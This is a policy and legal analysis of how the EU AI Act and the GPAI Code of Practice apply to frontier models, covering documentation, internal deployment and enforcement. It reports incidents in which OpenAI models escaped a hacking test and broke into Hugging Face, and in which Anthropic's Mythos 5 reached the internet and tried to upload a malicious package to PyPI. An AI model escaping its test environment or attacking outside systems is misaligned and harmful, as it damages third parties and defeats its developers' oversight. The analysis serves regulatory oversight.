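The calendar includes no regulatory approval. The only waiting period has already ended without causing a delay, because the company confirmed its Framework in March. The company's own decision on 20 August is the step most likely to delay the launch. If the company found the risk of cyberattacks unacceptable and needed six weeks to add safeguards and retest, it would have to move the release to October.

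The Code makes more difference for a fast developer, such as the one in the earlier example that could train its model in three days and release it before the two-week notification deadline. If that developer signed the Code, it would have to complete the risk assessment before release, and four weeks of testing would take much longer than the training. If it had no Framework, it would also have to confirm one and then wait two weeks before release.

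However, all of these prior steps except appointing a representative come from the Code, which is voluntary. A signatory that released the model without finishing its assessment would break its commitment, and the Commission could argue that the signatory had also failed to assess and mitigate the risks under Article 55. The Commission would have to establish that breach under the Act itself, not the Code.

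### The documentation duty in the Act

The Act does not mention a Model Report. Its documentation duty, in Article 53(1)(a), requires providers to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and provide it to the AI Office and national authorities "upon request". A provider that has not signed the Code can therefore keep the documentation in-house until one of those authorities requests it.

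Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. Section 1 applies to all general-purpose models and covers, for example, their intended tasks, architecture, training data, compute and energy use. Section 2 adds three items for systemic-risk models: evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing and model adaptations, and the architecture of the system around the model. According to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the Code's transparency chapter covers Section 1, and Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter covers Section 2.

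Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep, for at least ten years after release, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safeguards. Signatories must also keep track of their main decisions on systemic risk, but they don't have to compile them until the AI Office asks.

Much of the Annex XI documentation overlaps with the Model Report, and the second draft of the Code would have included all of it in the report. The final text separates the two, so even a signatory sends the more detailed technical descriptions only on request. The main purpose of the Model Report is to argue that the risks are acceptable, which Annex XI does not require. A provider that has not signed the Code must still show that it meets Article 55, but it has no fixed date for doing so.

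The AI Office could ask such a provider for its documentation on the day of release, if it knew the date.

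## August 2025 to July 2026: a year of duties without sanctions

Until the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask a provider for its documentation but could not formally enforce the request. Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, calls the supervision before that date "very cooperative".

Providers' submissions from that year are confidential. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must file notifications, incident reports, Frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, a secure channel for documents. Outsiders must rely on the list of signatories and what companies chose to publish.

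### Who signed the Code

On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed that providers could use the Code to show compliance, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The first list had 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now has 22, including xAI, which signed only one chapter. At least one early signatory, Accexible, is no longer listed. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission does not explain the change.

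| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and 12 others: WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Other large developers that have not signed | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

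The three Chinese companies had not signed as of January 2026, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and they are not on the Commission's list either.

Fewer companies owe a Model Report than the number of signatures suggests. The safety chapter is meant for providers of systemic-risk models, and the Code's chairs expected only about 5 to 15 such providers. A company without such a model may still sign the chapter, but must then specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

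xAI said that the Code's safety part was useful but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules overreached, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed with reservations. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, although Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline.

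The European Commission accepted that companies signing the Code might need time to comply, for example to put the cybersecurity measures in place, because the Code had appeared only weeks before the duties began. It said it would treat signatories that fell short at first as acting in good faith, and not necessarily as having broken their commitments. It did not say when this leniency would end.

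### What a company must show if it does not sign

A provider that rejects the Code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares these measures with the Code's, so the provider may still end up using the Code as a checklist. For instance, a provider that uses no independent evaluators would have to explain why its internal tests are good enough.

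The Commission also warns non-signatories that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. It expects to need more detail from them on how they modify a model over its lifetime. This applies to xAI for the transparency and copyright chapters, and to Meta for all three chapters.

Non-signatories have more freedom on timing, however. They too must notify the Commission within two weeks, but the Commission's guidance does not tie their compliance report to a model's release. The EU SEND instructions describe it as a report on how a provider "intend[s] to comply", which sounds like one general document, not one for each model. A signatory must deliver at least an interim Model Report by a model's launch. Meta has no such deadline, so the AI Office could learn less before launch about Meta's models than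 about OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Models already on the market

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. They do not have to retrain such a model or make it "unlearn" data if doing so is technically or economically infeasible, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a provider that lacks some of the required information must disclose and justify the gap.

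The transitional rule covers many of the known systemic-risk models. Almost all of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists as probably having passed the compute threshold date from mid-2025 or earlier, so providers may not have to notify the Commission about most of them until 2027.

The rule is less clear for updates. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 and fine-tuned it into a much more capable version in March 2026. The Commission's guidelines treat everything developed from one pre-training run as the same model. The company could argue that its model was already on the market in June 2025 and that nothing is due until August 2027. The Commission could reply that the transition period exists to spare companies from reworking old products, not to exempt new ones. The Commission's argument fits the purpose of the rule better, but the company's follows from the Commission's own definition.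 The question will matter less as developers replace their 2025 base models.

### OpenAI's published Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is one of the more detailed public summaries of a Framework. It also serves as the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires.

The publication date does not show when the AI Office received the full Framework. If OpenAI notified a model on 16 August 2025, when the Commission expected the first notifications, the Code required it to confirm a Framework by 13 September and give the Office access within five business days of confirming it. The public summary appeared more than eight months later.

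OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. A model reaches the second biological or chemical tier, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. All of this is in line with the Code's acceptance rule.

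OpenAI's treatment of harmful manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code. This is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess before release, but OpenAI has no tiers for it and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, which depend on how people use a model at scale. The Code allows criteria other than tiers, so the lack of tiers is not in itself a breach, but the public document gives no other criteria for deciding when this risk is acceptable.

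The document also does not link each tier to particular safeguards or estimate when OpenAI's models will reach the next tier. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a Framework to do both. The full version may contain this information. If it doesn't, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for a revision.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its sample tier for cyberattacks is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The template pairs this tier with a specific level of security against theft and with identity checks for users. METR warns that the template is not state-of-the-art and may not make the risks acceptable, but an outsider could at least check whether a model had reached the tier. OpenAI's second cyber tier, which refers to "substantial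 capability uplift to small organizations", leaves far more to judgement.

The two documents also differ on the six-monthly update of the Model Report. In METR's version, a company may skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies such as deceiving users) and affordances (which include the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI could therefore give an old model many new tools and still skip the scheduled update, although a separate clause requires an update if new integrations materially increase the risk.

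OpenAI also names its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU. Article 54 requires only providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative before release, so an American developer can avoid the one explicit condition for release in Chapter V by making a European subsidiary the provider. The public loses little by this, since the Commission can then hold a company within the EU responsible.

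Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published a broader account of its compliance, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). OpenAI writes that it tests models extensively before release, publishes system cards (public reports on a model's safety tests) with major releases and brings in outside experts. It does not say in the account which models it has notified the Commission about or when it delivered any Model Report.

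### Release dates and public safety reports

System cards contain some of the same information as Model Reports, so their publication dates are an indirect clue to whether a company had its safety evidence ready at launch.

| Model | Release | Public safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | System card, 7 August 2025 | None |
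| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | System card, 24 November 2025 | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic could each have published a system card on the day of release and still used the Code's extension of 15 business days for the Model Report. They had evidently written up their tests by then, so they would have had little practical reason to send the AI Office a full report much later. But a system card need not contain the random samples of test results, the detailed case for accepting the risks or the six-month development plan that a Model Report requires.

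Grok 4's gap would have been twice as long as that extension. It was not a breach, because xAI released the model before the duties began and had not yet signed the safety chapter. But it shows that a leading developer could launch a model well before publishing a safety report on it. Three releases are too few to establish whether the Code changed developers' practices, especially as OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing system cards before it existed.

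An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about how much companies were telling the AI Office. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A member of parliament would not normally see confidential incident reports, so the complaint is weak evidence that OpenAI failed to file one.

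### How good the documents are

The most detailed scoring of company Frameworks comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies' public Frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion.

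Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have scored higher by adopting practices that others already used. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

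These percentages do not measure compliance with the Code, because the criteria come from elsewhere. The researchers also scored only whether a commitment existed, not its quality or whether the company kept it. The most relevant finding for the Code is that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is prepared to accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The Code requires measurable tiers, so a company that sent the AI Office the same text would have had trouble meeting that requirement.

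Stelling and colleagues also found that companies kept a lot of discretion over important decisions. Many wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, and several measured their risks against their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. The Code's changelog rule should make such changes visible to the AI Office, though not necessarily to the public.

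*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had already matched existing company practices to the Code's measures. No study appears to have scored the confidential Frameworks or Model Reports themselves, and probably only the AI Office could do so for all signatories.

The Centre for the Governance of AI convened experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity to examine biological risk. Their October 2026 report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, concludes that the present rules leave providers considerable discretion over how they test for and report these risks. Methods, baselines and formats differ so much that the AI Office would struggle to compare companies' results.

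The choice of baseline alone can change a test's result. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Another company might compare its model with today's search engines and chatbots. The same model would look more dangerous in the first test because the 2021 tools are weaker. A common baseline would let the Office compare how much help models give, but it would not determine how much is too much.

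GovAI also criticises the focus on ordinary public releases. Providers pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, which give selected users a model with fewer restrictions. Outsiders can also see little of how companies respond to worrying findings. GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting biological test results and a named response for each capability threshold. Companies could adopt many of these under the present Code, but some would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

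METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is a rare chance to compare a public document with the evidence behind it. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It found the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave METR a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the published evidence alone would have.

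This is one report from one company, and it was not a Model Report under the Code. But it is a good reason to give a regulator the unredacted text, since outsiders who read only the public version would have been too reassured. It also shows that reading such a report properly takes specialists who can dispute its reasoning.

### Cost, confidentiality and duplication

In the blog post announcing Google's signature, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements that expose trade secrets or slow approvals could hold back AI in Europe. The concern about trade secrets has some merit, because a Model Report describes a model's architecture, its training methods and the company's plans for the next six months, all of which would interest a competitor. Confidential filing addresses most of this concern but makes public scrutiny much harder.

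Duplication is a fair complaint too, but companies can reduce it. A large developer may owe a Framework and a report on each model in both California and the EU, on top of its own safety policy and system cards. OpenAI covers both legal regimes in one Framework and treats the Model Report as equivalent to California's "Transparency Report". It still keeps its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, separate, partly because it wants definitions that do not depend on legal compute thresholds. METR's template also combines the European and Californian requirements, and anyone may copy it for free.

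The cost of testing differs between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran extensive safety tests, so much of their added work is documentation and legal review. A smaller developer that crosses the compute threshold for the first time may have to build a testing team. The Code's allowance for less detailed reports does not remove that cost.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so the compute threshold, the two-week notification, the documentation duty and the duties for systemic-risk models are unchanged. The Commission also keeps its power to adjust the threshold by delegated act.

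The AI Office and the board of national representatives used to assess jointly whether a code was adequate. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission does this itself and must take "utmost account" of the board's opinion. The amendment also removes the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It was never clear how far such approval would have bound companies that had not signed the Code, but the Commission can no longer use it to extend the Code to Meta or DeepSeek.

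The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but doesn't specify a budget or number of staff. It gives the Office new powers over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These powers apply to systems such as chatbots, not to the models inside them, although the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the powers as applying to model providers.

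Under one of the new powers, the AI Office is now responsible for the third-party conformity assessments that some high-risk systems in this group need before they go on the market. It must entrust the work to accredited outside bodies. Because of the exceptions for regulated products, this power mainly covers some biometric systems, such as certain facial recognition tools.

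## 2026: models kept in-house or shared with a few partners

Most of the documents a provider owes are due by the day a model goes on the EU market. If the company never releases the model, that day may never come. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The issue became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to selected partners and a model that OpenAI had never released took part in a break-in at another company.

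### Release to selected partners

A developer can place a model on the market without launching it publicly. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10) of the Act, it does so when it first supplies the model on the Union market as part of its business, and neither definition sets a minimum number of customers. A developer that supplies its model to a single bank in Frankfurt has therefore placed it on the market. If the developer has signed the Code, it must give the AI Office at least an interim Model Report by the day it first supplies the model.

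The developer could reply that its partners are only testing the model. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts "research, testing or development activity" before release. That description fits an outside evaluator who tests a model on the developer's behalf, but not a bank that uses the model to find security flaws in its own software, because the bank is already using it for its own business.

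A geographic argument is more promising. If all the partners are American and use the model in America, the developer has not supplied it on the Union market. But a multinational partner may also give its European staff access, and Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how authorities will interpret "on the Union market".

### The case that internal use is exempt

Does the Act apply to a model that a company uses only internally? The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* answers "Generally, no", and several provisions support this:

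- Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the market. For AI systems it adds "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but it does not add this for models.
- Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market.
- Article 3(63) excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release.
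- Under recital 97, the duties for models "should apply once" the models are on the market.

A company that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP purely for experiments and has no plan to release it has a strong case that it need not notify the Commission, even though the run is ten times the threshold. The Commission believes that notification can be due during development, but only for models that the provider intends for the market. If the company later decided to release the model, the two-week notification period would presumably start with that decision.

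The argument is weaker once the company starts using the model in its work. Article 2(8) exempts research and development "regarding" a model, which means work on the model, not work done with it. An in-house lawyer who uses a model to draft contracts is not researching it. Pistillo therefore reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. The boundary between research and use is blurred, though, because employees who use a model every day also discover its faults, and the developer may keep training it in response.

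### The case that the Act covers internal use

Andrš (2026) takes the opposite view from Weil, arguing in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". Pistillo's memorandum sets out two ways to reach this conclusion.

One approach is to read "placing on the market" very broadly. The Act counts supply for use as well as for sale, and the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". A developer that gives a model to its own European staff might meet both conditions. But few people would say that a firm places a tool on the market by building it for its own use. This reading would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, as Pistillo concedes.

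The better argument relies on recital 97. When a company integrates its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*. Putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union". A model on its own is of little use to employees, so a company turns it into a system by adding an interface, tools and access permissions. On this reasoning, a developer that offers a coding agent to its Dublin office has placed the underlying model on the market.

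Recital 97 also contains an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines contain the same exception, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* shows, and Weil relies on it. However, Weil's answer leaves out the recital's further statement that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission concluded in its Q&A that the exception does not apply to these models. Weil's answer is therefore sound for ordinary models but doubtful for the most capable ones.

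Even the ordinary exception may cover little of what an AI company does. Google DeepMind, for example, used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, to improve its data centres, chip design and the training of those models. Google could argue that it would have managed without the agent, but that would be harder to argue for a company whose product depends on code that an internal model writes and checks.

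The broad reading has weaknesses. It depends on a recital, which cannot add to the articles, and Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. The "relevant" obligations might be only those that apply to models already on the market. Because the system must be for use in the Union, an American developer could avoid the rule by denying access to its European staff.

Pistillo's main reply is that the narrow reading is perverse because the Act would then cover a company's internal systems if they ran on weaker, specialised models, but not the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. This is a good argument about the law's purpose, though lawmakers may have wanted lighter rules for models than for systems.

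A company could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 distinguishes this from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo draws the line by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and normally involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that improves the company's training methods.

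Scale is a poor test of whether work is scientific research, since CERN does pure science with enormous machines. Purpose is also hard to judge, because basic research often ends up in a product. But the word "sole" in the research exemption excludes a general-purpose model that also writes the company's software.

On balance, the broad reading is more convincing if employees in the EU use the systemic-risk model in their daily work. The narrow reading is more convincing if the company only experiments with the model or keeps it outside the EU. The table applies these conclusions to models above the compute threshold.

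| Situation | On the EU market? | Notification | Model Report, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, with an EU release planned | Not yet | Due | Due by release |
| Experiments only, no release planned | No | Probably not due | No deadline |
| Daily use by staff in the EU | Disputed, probably yes | Probably due | Probably due by first use |
| Daily use by staff outside the EU only | Probably not | Probably not due | No deadline |
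| Supplied to selected partners in the EU | Yes | Due | Due by first supply |

The third row would be a large change in practice. If first use by staff in the EU places a model on the market, a signatory has to finish its risk assessment and Model Report before its engineers in Dublin can use the model.

The Code is broader than the Act's wording on this point, since its acceptance rule covers the use of a model as well as its release. Signatories must also consider whether a model can automate AI research, which is mainly a concern inside AI companies. But the Code exists to show compliance with the Act, so a signatory could argue that it made no promises about models the Act doesn't cover.

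### Mythos: a restricted release and a negotiated test

Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026 as too dangerous for public access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the company limited a version called Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, after the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to verified partners and Fable 5 to the general public. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5.

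Later that month the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, kept access to the preview. Anthropic had promised the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5 in June, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), but Constantin reports that the order cut the agency off.

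By 27 June, Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). The US government later lifted the restrictions on foreigners, and Anthropic gradually restored their access. BDM writes that the episode revived a European debate about dependence on American AI and the risk of a "kill switch" in Washington.

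On 10 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, "following our constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, but it still had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to verified organisations on 1 September with improved abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

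BDM seems to be mistaken in placing ENISA's access under Article 55, which obliges a provider to evaluate its own model but does not give any authority a right to use it. Article 92 gives the power to evaluate a provider's model to the Commission, not to ENISA. Regnier described the outcome of a negotiation. Under the Act's wording, Anthropic could have refused ENISA access without breaching Article 55, and granting it did not fulfil any duty to notify or report to the AI Office.

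It is not publicly known whether Anthropic notified the Commission of Mythos or sent the AI Office a Model Report on it. Regnier's statement mentions neither, but both would be confidential, so the omission is not evidence that Anthropic failed to file them.

Anthropic has signed the whole Code, so if Fable 5 is a systemic-risk model and went on the EU market in June, the AI Office should have received a full or interim Model Report by then. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from the same pre-training run, the Commission treats them as one model, and the full report had to describe both versions and the differences in their safeguards. In that case, the AI Office would have had information about Mythos 5 while ENISA was still waiting to try it. If Anthropic trained the two separately, the deadline for Mythos 5 depends on when the first partner in the EU received it.

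The same applies to Mythos 5.1. If it is an update of the same model, Anthropic had to finish an updated report before releasing it. A report confirmed on 31 August had to be delivered by 7 September. ENISA's lack of access to the new version therefore doesn't mean that the AI Office had no information about it.

The US government used its power to stop models, cutting off users who already had access. The Commission could not have issued a comparable order in June because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

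### Hugging Face: an incident before release

OpenAI models escaped from an in-house test of their hacking skills and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later stated in a technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role", as Andrš notes. Customers could not use this model, yet it helped to harm another company. That undermines the main justification for exempting work before release, which is that a model poses little danger to outsiders until they can use it.

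It is less clear whether the Act applies. A cybersecurity evaluation is testing, which Article 2(8) expressly exempts, so a model that OpenAI had only tested would probably fall outside the Act. If employees in the EU also used the model for their ordinary work, the Act would cover it under the broad reading. Calling it a "research model" would not by itself exempt it, because research on future products is not exempt once a company has put the model into service.

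*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office as well as to the public. Brando Benifei had earlier complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. His complaint was therefore at least incomplete, though he may have been right that the post came first.

Bastians and Herbosch argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "relevant information about serious incidents", so whether an incident must be reported depends on which model was involved and how much harm resulted.

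More than one OpenAI model took part in the break-in. If one of them was a systemic-risk model already on the EU market, OpenAI had a duty to report a serious incident involving it, regardless of the internal model's status. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty would have depended on the disputed reading of recital 97. Whether the AI Office learns of an incident could therefore depend on which models a company happened to include in a test.

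The other uncertainty is whether an incident causes the kind of harm the Act covers. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Breaking into a platform that many other developers rely on could meet this definition, for example if it seriously damaged property, but a near miss may not.

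In September, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test and tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, BDM reports. Anthropic had already released the model to partners, so the Act was more likely to cover it. But if the attempt harmed nobody, it probably wasn't a serious incident under the Act, even though it was a worrying sign of what the model might do.

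A company that is unsure can report anyway. According to act legal, the Commission has published a template for incident reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes reporting less risky, but in doubtful cases the AI Office still depends on the company being willing to come forward. The AI Office has since sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### If the strongest models stay in-house

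Such cases may become more common. Pistillo notes that the models AI companies use internally are often their most capable at the time, and a company may keep one in-house permanently. It has a commercial reason to if the model speeds up its research, and Andrš writes that AI companies have already described AI systems as heavily involved in that research. It may also have a safety reason, as Anthropic did when it judged Mythos too dangerous to release to the public.

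Withholding a dangerous model from the public is consistent with the Code's acceptance rule, but on the narrow reading it would also deprive the AI Office of most of its sources of information. The Model Report would have no deadline, and the six-monthly updates would not apply, since they cover only models on the market. The company would not have to publish a summary of the training data or report serious incidents involving the model. If it had never planned a release, it would not have to notify the Commission. If it had planned one and decided against it after notifying, the Commission would have little more than a compute figure.

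The AI Office would then know least about the most capable models, though it might learn something from documents about other models. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, the six-month development plan in a signatory's Model Report must cover any other AI models the company will use for the work. A company that planned to improve its public chatbot with an unreleased model would have to mention that model. However, the Code requires only a high-level description, so the Office might learn that the internal model exists without seeing any of its test results.

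California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo notes. The EU AI Act has no explicit equivalent. The Commission could adopt the broad reading in its guidelines, as it largely did in its Q&A, but only a court ruling or an amendment to the EU Act would settle the question.

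## Enforcement since August 2026: the powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from a provider (Article 91), test its models (Article 92), require it to change or recall them (Article 93), and fine it (Article 101).

### From information requests to fines

The Commission will normally start with an information request. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may ask for the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

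The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of national representatives, on either of two grounds:

- It wants to check the provider's compliance, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a systemic-risk model, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

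If the AI Office suspects that a company tested its model badly, it must request the company's tests and find the response inadequate before running its own. It can skip this request if it suspects that the model is dangerous. In both cases, the Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Under the same article, it can ask for mitigation if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

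The list of measures the Commission can request from providers is oddly drafted. It omits compliance with Article 55, so the Commission cannot simply tell a provider to carry out a missing risk assessment. It also requires an evaluation before the Commission requests an extra safeguard, but not before it requests a recall. The Commission would still struggle to defend a recall without evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

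The Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a provider that refuses. A provider can avoid a formal measure by offering commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. The Commission may make those commitments binding and close the matter. Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, according to the recital that SpringLex reproduces. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure.

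Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The article sets no lower maximum for small firms.

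The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must have:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act,
- ignored an information request or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly,
- failed to comply with a measure, or
- refused access for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it infringed the rules intentionally or negligently. This protects a developer that documents an honest estimate of its training compute if the estimate later turns out to be wrong. The fine must reflect how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

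### The procedural rules

The Commission published draft procedural rules in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. So for eight days the Commission had its powers but not the detailed procedure for using them.

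The rules on evaluations let the Commission ask for a model's weights (its parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what its testers do. This prevents the provider from learning the test questions and training its next model on them.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because AI companies are their main clients.

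Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. The provider also gets access to the file. The company itself receives redacted documents, and only named outside lawyers and experts see the full versions.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the infringement is continuing, the five years start when the infringement ends. For example, if a company should have notified by 15 February 2027 but does so on 15 March, the Commission can fine it until March 2032. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

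The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, a power that the Act's articles do not mention. The Commission may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, one that looks convincing at first sight. The measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

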